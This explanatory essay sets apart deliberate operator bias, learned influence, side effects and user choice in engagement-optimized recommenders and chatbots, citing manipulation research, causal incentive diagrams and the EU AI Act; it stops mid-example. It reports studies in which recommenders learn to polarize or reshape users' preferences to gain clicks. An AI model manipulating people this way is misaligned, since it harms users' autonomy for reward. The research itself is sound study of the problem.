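# Telling Deliberate AI Influence Apart from the Side Effects of Engagement Optimization

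## Four explanations for the same skewed output

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video on YouTube. Most large platforms tune theirs for engagement, meaning measured reactions like clicks, replies, watch time or thumbs-up. Some developers similarly train chatbots on users' ratings. Both kinds of system can shift what people see, believe or want. These shifts can have different causes, which are hard to tell apart because they can leave identical traces.

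On a hypothetical platform, researchers compare the ranked feed with a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Angry posts from one political side make up 10 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed and 20 of every 100 in the ranked feed. Amplification is how much more often a system shows some content than a stated baseline would, so the ranked feed amplifies these posts twofold relative to the chronological feed. A different baseline could give a different number. At least four explanations fit this result.

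- Operator's tilt: the people who run the platform wanted that side's posts to travel further and set up the system accordingly.
- Learned influence: the system makes users angrier because angry users react more and reactions raise its score. Nobody asked for this.
- Side effect: the system chases reactions, angry posts happen to get a lot of them, and users grow angrier along the way. Their growing anger plays no part in why the system ranks as it does.
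- User choice and content supply: users went looking for these posts, and writers on that side have learned to produce the kind that draws replies.

### How a feed gets its order

Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pieces together how the big platforms rank posts, partly from the internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook. A fast, rough filter first cuts everything the platform could show down to a few hundred candidates. On Facebook these came mainly from a user's friends and the pages they follow, while on YouTube any video can qualify. A machine-learned model then estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, comment on it, share it and so on, based on how similar users reacted to similar posts.

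Next comes a score. In 2018 Facebook introduced a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", which at its core is a weighted sum of those estimates:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,P(k\mid u,i)$$

$P(k\mid u,i)$ is the predicted chance that user $u$ reacts to item $i$ in way $k$, and $w_k$ is a weight that staff chose by hand for that kind of reaction. Facebook then adjusted the result for how close the user was to the poster. The feed runs roughly from highest score to lowest, though the company moves some posts for variety and demotes some that it wants fewer people to see. Position matters a good deal because most people never reach the bottom. Instagram reported that in 2016 users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

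Every like, comment and ignored post then joins the behavioural record, and engineers retrain the model on that record. The model therefore learns from reactions to posts that an earlier version of it showed people.

An invented example shows how the four explanations work in this system. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 10. The model predicts that an ordinary post will get 40 likes and 6 comments per 10,000 showings, so the post scores 100 points. An angry post from the favoured side scores 150 points in each of the cases below.

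| Explanation | How the angry post gets to 150 |
|---|---|
| Operator's tilt | Its predicted reactions are the same as the ordinary post's (100 points), and staff have told the system to multiply by 1.5 |
| Learned influence | 100 points for immediate reactions, plus 50 for the extra reactions the system has learned to expect later from an angrier user |
| Side effect | 20 likes and 13 comments (20 + 130), because anger draws comments. Users also become angrier over time, which counts for nothing in the score |
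| User choice and content supply | 20 likes and 13 comments again, because these users were already angry and came for such posts, and writers supply them |

Under each explanation, the feed ranks posts by the same scores, 150 against 100. A researcher who records only what appears on the screen therefore finds the same 20 angry posts in 100 and cannot identify the cause. Even the arithmetic is the same for the side-effect and user-choice explanations. They differ in whether the feed made users angry or users were already angry before using it, which no record of exposure shows.

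A system can learn to influence people only if their later reactions count somewhere in its training or tuning. A long-horizon system's score counts them directly, because it adds up many reactions over time. A myopic system's score covers only the next reaction, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the outer loop of retraining and tuning might still push such a system toward long-term influence if that makes the company the most money.

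The size of a skew doesn't help much either. In a simulation for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan reduced the probability that users would see a post as it spread from person to person. A 10% reduction left the post's reach almost unchanged, but a 20% reduction shrank it tenfold. The exact figures depend on a simplified model, but a small adjustment can evidently have a large effect, so large amplification is not a sign of a large or determined intervention.

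Skewed output can also look deliberate when it probably isn't. The same essay discusses online ads that feature earwax and toenail fungus. Narayanan thinks these ads almost certainly result from optimizing click-through rates, though it's easy to imagine someone behind them enjoying the disgust of millions. So few people click on any ad that a revolting one counts as a success if 0.1% click on it out of morbid curiosity. The click-through rate doesn't show that many others recoil and leave the page.

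Carroll and colleagues think the spread of angry content is likely due at least in part to network effects and to supply and demand. They also find it consistent with recommenders having learned to detect which posts provoke anger and to rank them higher for that reason. As evidence that real systems may have learned this, they mention that companies have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait. This evidence seems fairly weak, because it shows that such posts were ranking high, which we would expect under any of the four explanations.

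If a post annoys a user and the annoyance leads them to comment, the momentary change in mood contributed to the score, even in a myopic system. A lasting change, such as more hostility toward the other party next month, contributed nothing. For the same ranking, the effect on mood can therefore be learned influence while the effect on hostility is a side effect, so a claim about "influence" needs to specify which change it is about.

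Real platforms presumably mix the four. Narayanan thinks that negativity on Twitter and the supposed rabbit holes on YouTube emerge from people and algorithms adapting to each other, and that blaming one or the other is a mistake. If he is right, the useful question about a given skew is often how much each cause contributes, which is a causal matter that exposure data still cannot establish.

### Incentives and intent

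Carroll and colleagues study manipulation that AI systems carry out without their designers intending it, and sort the existing definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if changing people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or psychological state would increase its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and harm is how badly the change affects them.

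They distinguish incentive from intent because a system can have the first without the second. A recommender might be able to earn much more reward by making its users angrier but never learn to do so, because it had too little data or training, because the model was too small, or because training settled on another strategy that worked well enough. The reverse is also possible, since a system with random initial settings could, with tiny probability, behave in a thoroughly manipulative way before any reward had shaped it. Analyzing the objective therefore shows which behavior would be rewarded, but someone still has to check whether the system behaves that way.

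The case for requiring intent in a definition of manipulation is that a system can meet the conditions on the other three axes by accident. Many systems learn by trying out actions more or less at random, and one of these actions may happen to be covert, harmful and rewarded by the objective. Under a definition built from those three axes alone, this would count as manipulation, although the system does not do it consistently and may never do it again. Carroll and colleagues consider such a definition too lax.

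As an argument against requiring intent, the paper notes that researchers disagree on how to measure a system's intent and how much of it should count. Several proposed definitions depend on the system's own model of the world and on what it is trying to maximize. In language models, and in many systems that learn by trial and error, both are implicit in the network and hard to extract. A behavioural test, which asks whether the system would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, avoids part of this problem. A regulator who had to prove intent might never manage it. The origin of the behaviour would also matter little under a definition based on what happens to people. The paper does not decide whether intent should be required.

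Much of this disagreement depends on the definition's purpose. The effect on users may be enough to decide whether they need protection, but intent matters a lot for predicting what a system will do after a repair. If the platform demoted angry posts, a system that had merely learned to draw comments would move on to whatever else draws them, whether or not it makes anyone angry, while one that had learned to make users angry would favour other material that makes them angry.

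The two remaining axes, covertness and harm, are also disputed. Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation probably has to be hidden, because a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) offers guilt trips as a counterexample, since victims often recognise them and they still seem manipulative. Harm is difficult to assess because somebody has to judge which changes in people are bad. Some researchers avoid that judgment by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but their definition then includes software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster, which would be useless if it weren't designed to change what pupils know.

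### Whose intent, and the case in between

So far "intent" has meant a property of the system, and only in a minimal sense. Carroll and colleagues stress that they make no claim about machine minds, and that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build. An operator's intent, by contrast, is a fact about people, and the evidence for it consists of instructions, emails, meeting notes and code changes. Someone who hard-codes a boost for one party's posts intends the skew, even though the ranking model only multiplies numbers. In learned influence, the operator wanted clicks, and the system learned to get them by influencing users' moods.

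An operator may know that its platform will change people and carry on, even though the change is not its goal. This case falls between wanting the change and being unaware of it. Lawyers call it direct intent when a person acts in order to bring about a result, and indirect intent when the person pursues some other goal knowing that the result will follow. A foreseen side effect of a platform fits the definition of indirect intent, because the operator knew about the change and accepted it for the sake of engagement.

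Facebook's 2018 formula shows how one explanation can turn into another. Its stated goal was to show people less from media and brands and more from friends and family. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the company realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Content that provoked outrage was gaining reach, the opposite of the intended effect. On this account, the outrage was a plain side effect until the company found out. After that, any of it that Facebook could have removed but chose to leave was a foreseen side effect, even if the feed itself had not changed.

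It is debatable how much of the skew the operator could have removed. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of their recommendation algorithms. If he is right, showing that the operator knew about the skew isn't enough to show that it accepted the skew. One would also have to show that the operator had an alternative and turned it down.

Definitions of intent disagree about whether a foreseen side effect is intended. Henry Ashton, a co-author of *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, earlier adapted a definition from criminal law. In its most basic form, a system intends a result if it had other options, could observe the result, foresaw it, and stood to benefit from it. A foreseen side effect meets the first three conditions but can fail the fourth, because a platform may benefit from the comments but not from the bitterness. The philosopher Marcia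 Baron's account of human manipulation is broader. The paper reports that she requires only that the manipulator intend some aim and be reckless about how to reach it. An operator who ignored its own researchers would seem to meet that standard.

Outsiders can at least establish foresight in some cases. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that before Meta launched its celebrity chatbots in 2023, it spent "thousands of hours" on adversarial testing to keep them away from risky subjects. Krook argues that this testing and the earlier public failures of other companies' chatbots make the problems of such products readily foreseeable. This evidence doesn't show that Meta foresaw a particular harm to a particular user, but a company can hardly claim it never considered a problem it tested for.

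### What hangs on the answer

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For a side effect, the natural remedy is to change the metric, as YouTube did in 2012 when it moved from click-through rate to expected watch time after sexualized and misleading thumbnails had spread across the site. Facebook's experience in 2018 shows that a new metric can bring a new side effect. Learned influence calls for retraining the system with an objective, or a restricted set of actions, that no longer rewards changing people. An operator's tilt calls for holding somebody responsible, and retraining would achieve nothing if the instruction stayed in place. If users and writers produced the skew themselves, the ranking may not need repair, though a platform could still decide to counteract the skew.

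Legal tests also differ, sometimes for the same conduct. Carroll and colleagues note that financial market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule written for this problem. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission's first proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and negotiators later added the words about effect.

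The AI Act's ban on manipulation uses the words "purposefully" and "effect", which seem to conflict, and the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* try to reconcile them. In the Commission's reading, the ban can apply if the provider (the company that supplies the system) or the deployer (whoever puts it to use) intends to distort behaviour, but it doesn't require that intent. The objective may even belong to the system itself. The guidelines expressly include manipulation that no human intended, including techniques a system learns from its training data, and cite the paper by Carroll and colleagues on this point.

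Side effects are partly exempt. The European Commission would not treat manipulative behaviour as purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the company took appropriate preventive and mitigating measures wherever significant harm was reasonably likely. Similarly, *Recital 29*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, states that one may be unable to presume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion is caused by factors outside the system and beyond the company's control that the company could not reasonably have foreseen.

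These readings are provisional. The guidelines are non-binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. The ban has applied since February 2025, but its enforcement rules were due to apply only from 2 August 2026. When the Commission consulted member states for its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), their representatives repeatedly said they still lacked practical experience and concrete cases.

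The hypothetical feed would probably escape the ban under any of the four explanations. Showing twice as many angry posts does not by itself demonstrate significant harm to identifiable people. The European Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. An email from the chief executive ordering the tilt would establish intent, but not the harm or the causal link.

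## How an ordinary objective comes to reward changing people

Suppose a news app scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. One user clicks on politics half the time and sport half the time, so a predictor with no other information about her will be right about 50% of the time. The recommender can improve its score by learning more about her, for instance that she reads sport at weekends. Its score can also rise because her habits change. Once she clicks on politics 90% of the time, even a predictor that always predicts politics is right 90% of the time. Both routes raise accuracy, though whoever chose that measure presumably intended only the first.

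Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives, caused by the system's own behaviour. In a recommender, the same users may come to want different things, or the mix of users may change because some types stay and others leave. A feed that bores moderate readers until they quit becomes more accurate without changing anyone's mind. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when drivers heed a collision warning and avoid the predicted crash.

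Whether a system takes the second route depends on more than its score, and Krueger and colleagues separate three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. On the news app, an incentive to drive people away is present whenever some types of user are harder to predict than others. It may stay hidden because the training method does not account for how today's recommendations affect who uses the app tomorrow. Even a revealed incentive may go unpursued, for instance if another strategy performs better.

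Hiding from a system the incentive to change people's preferences does not give it a reason to keep those preferences fixed. Users can still change their minds after reading a good argument, and Krueger and colleagues think this is often desirable.

### The path from recommendation to reward

To work out whether an incentive is present, researchers can draw a causal influence diagram, a chart of what affects what in a system's situation. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a content recommender as one of their examples. A square stands for the decision, which is the choice of posts. Circles stand for facts about the world, such as the user's opinions, and a diamond stands for the reward, here clicks. Arrows run from causes to effects. The user's original opinions shape the system's model of the user, which informs the choice of posts. From there two routes lead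 to the reward:

- posts → clicks
- posts → user's later opinions → clicks

In the diagram, there can be an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions don't, because no arrow leads to them from the posts. *Agent Incentives* calls such an incentive an instrumental control incentive, because controlling the variable is a means to the reward. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a formal definition of intent relies on the same graphical criteria.

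The definition behind the rule compares two expected rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{observations}]\neq \mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{observations}]$$

Here $U$ is the reward, measured in clicks, and $X$ is a variable such as the user's mood. The right-hand side is the expected number of clicks on the system's usual posts. The left-hand side is the expected number of clicks on the same posts if the user were in the mood that a different selection, $d$, would have produced. If the usual posts get 100 clicks from a calm user but would get 120 from a user angered by other posts, the difference of 20 is due entirely to the change in mood. An instrumental control incentive exists if the two sides differ under every optimal policy, meaning every rule for choosing posts that earns the maximum reward.

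This separates learned influence from side effects fairly cleanly. Suppose every optimal policy happens to make users lonelier, but loneliness has no effect on clicks. The diagram then has an arrow into loneliness but no route from there to the reward, so the system has no incentive to make users lonelier. Likewise, a route to the reward runs through next month's opinions in the diagram of a long-horizon system, but not in that of a myopic one.

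A diagram without such a path is evidence against learned influence, provided that it includes everything that shapes the system. Finding a path establishes much less, because it shows only that some set of quantities consistent with the arrows would create an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't compare how strong different incentives are. Carroll and colleagues point out in their paper on manipulation that it is often unclear which variables to draw and how to connect them. They add that the incentive depends on how much power the system has over people. If changing users is very difficult, the system may gain nothing by it.

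*Agent Incentives* also proposes a way to cut the path. The designers could reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the original user, instead of actual clicks. Changing the user would then not increase the reward. The predictions must exclude the effects of earlier posts, so the model's developers might train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, see a practical problem with this. A user who became interested in politics without the feed's influence would keep getting very little of it, because the reward would still be based on her old tastes. Updating the model would solve this only if its designers could tell her own changes from those the feed had caused.

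### Two small tests

A diagram shows which incentives are present. To test which ones a given training method reveals, Krueger and colleagues built environments simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of software.

In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers each round and tries to minimize its squared error. Both numbers average zero, and the second always has a variance of 1. The first number has a variance of $\sigma^2$ in one state of the environment and is always 0 in the other, which makes it perfectly predictable there. The next round is in this predictable state exactly when the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number.

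If a number has mean zero and variance $v$, predicting $c$ gives an expected squared error of $v+c^2$.

| Prediction for the second number | Error on the second number now | Error on the first number next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $\sigma^2$ |
| Just above 0.5 | about 1.25 | 0 |

The higher prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from it in the next round, so a far-sighted learner gains from it whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25. With $\sigma^2=1$, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected total error of 2 per round, while one that always predicts just above 0.5 has about 1.25 after the first round. The second learner predicts the second number less accurately, but its total error is lower because it has made the first number easier to predict, just as the news app made its reader easier to predict.

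Ordinary gradient training passes this test because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current round's error. This pulls the second prediction towards zero. The next round's variance is not part of the calculation.

The result changes with population-based training, which developers use to tune learning systems automatically. It trains many learners side by side. After a set number of rounds, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their error in the last round before each replacement. If noise has pushed one learner's second prediction above 0.5, its expected error in the ranking round is about 1.25 with $\sigma^2=1$, compared with 2 for learners without that shift, so it is more likely to be copied. Large populations trained this way often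 failed the test, although the loss function had not changed.

In the second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Defected last round | Cooperated last round |
|---|---|---|
| Defects now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but a steady cooperator gets 0 per round and a steady defector gets −0.5. The learner's discount factor was zero, so only the current reward counted and it should have defected. Learners almost always did so without the outer loop of population-based training, but with it they often cooperated, giving up reward in the current round to earn more in the next, even though their objective gave the next round no weight.

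Krueger and colleagues traced this to two mechanisms. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that added up rewards over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round, because the outer loop then supplied the long horizon that the inner loop lacked.

The other mechanism needs no outer loop. It appeared in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Because the agent mostly repeats its last move, its experience is largely of cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, and defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is about as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs the agent settled into cooperating most of the time. This result is more fragile. The experimenters had given each agent an artificial memory of a bad defection and started it in the cooperative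 state, and without that preparation every agent learned to defect.

These results support the warning by Carroll and colleagues that retraining and tuning might push even a myopic system towards long-term influence. A platform that compares versions of its recommender over several weeks and keeps the one with the best figures is also selecting over a longer period than a single click. The analogy is fairly loose, though, because population-based training copies the winners' learned parameters directly, many times in a run, which gives it more control over the result than most tuning methods have.

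Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. They ran many copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy at every step, so that if a learner invested in its environment, the next learner to arrive got the benefit. In both tests, this reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped the Q-learning agents from ever settling into cooperation.

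### A toy news feed

The same paper then simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, with loyal types arriving more often. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article the user will click and puts one at the top. The top article affects who uses the site, because the user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in that article. It also affects what users like, because the type's interest in that kind of article grows a little. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds.

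With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner and reached higher accuracy. The user base and users' interests both shifted faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left on the site.

Some of this drift would happen under any recommender, because the designers built it into the environment. The evidence for a revealed incentive is the extra drift under population-based training. But a more accurate recommender might cause more drift anyway by showing people more of what they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared population-based training with ordinary training at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more drift only when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. They conclude that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive. The comparison helps, but accuracy isn't an ideal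 control. A site with one type of user left is easy to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the drift.

The pattern also held only when the user types were about equally common at the start and the user base changed faster than individual interests.

Context swapping passed both unit tests but failed here, in the only setting that resembled a recommender, even a crude one. It made no significant difference to the drift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the site began with the same users but diverged, so the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another. Real platforms would presumably have this problem too, since user groups don't stay identical.

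### Longer and shorter horizons

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds that the horizon matters in three ways, which can have opposing effects, so shortening it may not remove an incentive created by later reactions. The paper defines influence relative to how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system trained to look five steps ahead can't learn a ten-step plan. It also gives later rewards time to make up for an early loss. In the paper's example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first attempt earns a reward of −100, because Bob still dislikes such material, and every later one earns 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so influencing Bob produces a net gain only when the horizon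 is longer than two steps. The paper proves a more general version for a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal.

The third effect favours long horizons. Clickbait raises engagement at once but erodes the user's trust, which lowers engagement later. A system that optimises only for the next step chooses clickbait every time, whereas one with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait reduces total engagement. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

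*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could change. One was trained to maximize immediate engagement and the other to maximize total engagement over the long run. Users whose preferences fell in either of two regions chose less randomly, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement from them. The researchers then used three methods to value the items that users had chosen.

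| How the chosen items score | Myopic recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By users' starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the preferences users would have developed with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got about 31% more engagement than the myopic one, with items that users would have valued at roughly nothing before their preferences shifted. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. An ordinary engagement dashboard would show only the difference in engagement, so the long-horizon system would look better.

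This shows what can happen under favourable conditions. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they say real settings needn't have this property.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions through its suggestions to maximize long-term engagement. They focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward.

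A recommender system usually records behaviour but not opinions. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. A correct causal diagram therefore needs a node for hidden opinions, with a path from recommendations through that node to later clicks. The system can learn to use this path without representing opinions, just by learning which sequences of posts lead to more clicks.

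Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering learnable if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting the user's hidden opinions. They say the system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training process would have taught it to recommend if recommendations couldn't affect later preferences. This second definition is close to the behavioural test of intent, and it is much harder to check. Someone would have to retrain the system where its recommendations had no effect on later preferences, which is possible in a simulation but not with real users.

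Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source, and the recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Showing users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies of polarization on social media but simplified it heavily.

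The Q-learning agent learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, apparently to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. By then the users had moved further left, and the agent showed them left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It used the same strategy with right-wing users, with left and right reversed.

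By a rough calculation, this can increase total clicks. At the starting odds, each right-wing article gets about 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one, so showing seven or eight of them loses a little over two clicks. If they moved the user all the way to the 75% limit, each of the last 15 articles would gain 0.35 expected clicks, for a total of a little over five.

The agent had no way to polarize centrist users, and it recommended what they already liked. The strategy also carried over to types of users not seen in training. Both results suggest that the agent was responding to the link between its recommendations and later clicks, not just showing people opposing political content by default.

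Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a simple comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned rewards similar to the agent's, and they find it worrying that the agent kept converging on tampering anyway. But the random phase includes three or four articles from the opposing side on average, so this policy polarized people a little too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a recommender could do equally well without polarizing people.

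### Long-horizon recommenders in use

Optimizing for the next reaction is still common in industry, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), but large platforms have also begun to optimize for what users do later. The paper describes work at Spotify that combines predictions of whether a user will briefly engage with an item and how strong a listening habit will follow. Its key hypothesis is that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping people form recurring habits with particular items, so changing users' behavior is part of the design.

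Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe a similar reward system at Pinterest in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. It credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, and gives later actions less weight. To decide which behaviour to reward, they looked for signs that an occasional user was about to become a regular one, meaning someone who was active on at most one day a week for two weeks and then on at least three days a week for the next two. About 4% of occasional users made this change. Pinterest now uses the rewards in its home feed, related pins, search and notifications, and engagement and retention rose in its live experiments.

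Here the operator openly wants to change people in one way, by getting them to come back more often, so that change isn't learned influence in the sense of something nobody asked for. It's unclear whether the system also changes users' tastes or moods along the way, because the reported gains would look the same if it had only found better pins for its existing users.

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing horizons directly. It tested a policy that maximizes reward over a whole session on a video platform against the usual kind, which maximizes the next reaction. The session-level policy raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. But it was trained in a simulator built from the existing short-term model, where the simulated user's recent history changed from one video to the next while the summary of the user's interests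 stayed fixed. The policy could therefore learn to exploit momentum within a session, but it had little chance to learn how to reshape someone's lasting interests. Data from real users later goes back into training, which might restore some of that chance.

A different experiment shows that the feedback loop operates on a live platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video service that tried to encourage users to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the service showed a randomly chosen group of users more videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and overall use rose by 2.18% during the campaign week. Usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content,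 learned from the campaign that they liked it, and then showed them more.

On that account, the recommender detected tastes that people already had. Some users may have acquired them during the campaign, though, and random assignment alone can't separate the two explanations, because it varied who saw the videos but not whether the algorithm learned from the responses. Either way, staff chose the boosted videos and wanted less late-night use. The system adapted to what users did, but it didn't select the videos for their effect on users' later behaviour, which a system pursuing the incentive would have done.

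In 2022 Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured", and gains in engagement don't measure it. A useful test would be to give users of a long-horizon recommender and users of a myopic one the same neutral feed afterwards and compare what they click. A lasting difference would show that the two systems had changed people differently. It would not show whether the long-horizon system behaved as it did because changing people increased its reward.

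## Testing intent by guaranteeing the outcome

One way to test whether a system changes people because it benefits from the change is to guarantee the change whatever the system does, then see whether it still behaves the same way. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues base their definition of intent on this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In the simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent as the one it took, had that outcome been guaranteed under the other action.

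The first example is insurance fraud. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payout is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 40, so the fire leaves him 60 better off than doing nothing. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would have no reason to start the fire. He therefore intended to get the payout. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and Bob would still prefer the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

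The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off. The robot could skip any of these steps that was certain to happen anyway, so it intends each of them. In this sense, a feed that shifted users' tastes to get more clicks would intend the shift, even though it is scored only on clicks.

### What the inequality compares

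The full definition compares the policy $\pi$ that the system follows with an alternative $\hat\pi$ that it could have followed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{\,Y_{\pi\mid W}}\Big]$$

The left-hand side is the total reward $U$ that the system expects from its own policy $\pi$. The right-hand side is the total it would expect from the alternative policy if certain outcomes were guaranteed. $Y$ is the set of variables fixed to guarantee them. The subscript means that each variable in $Y$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$, but only in the circumstances listed in $W$. If the right-hand side is at least as large as the left, the outcomes in $Y$ account for whatever advantage $\pi$ had over the alternative.

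This condition alone would count too many outcomes as intended. Guaranteeing Bob both the payout and the wrecked car also makes doing nothing worth 100, so the car would count as intended just because it was listed with the payout. Ward and colleagues therefore require $Y$ to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set satisfies the inequality. The payout satisfies it on its own, so the car is excluded.

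The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons, none sufficient alone. In another of the paper's examples, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she wouldn't donate for any one of these alone. Suppose the donation costs her 60 and each benefit is worth 40, so donating leaves her 60 ahead. Compared with donating, keeping her money would leave her worse off if she were guaranteed one benefit (40), but better off if she were guaranteed two (80). Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set, and she intends all three because each belongs to such a set. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but that is a side effect because it belongs to no minimal set.

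The inequality depends on what the system values and expects, which is hard to extract from real AI systems, so the paper adds a behavioural version. An observer guarantees the outcome in the system's actual environment and checks whether the policy changes. If the policy changes, the system intended the outcome.

This version builds on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent roughly as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximize profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The firm would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. An observer who looked only at what each of them does might conclude that both were optimizing something.

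### From watch time to taste

*The Reasons that Agents Act* applies the definition to a recommender that earns a reward of 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender has inferred which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive.

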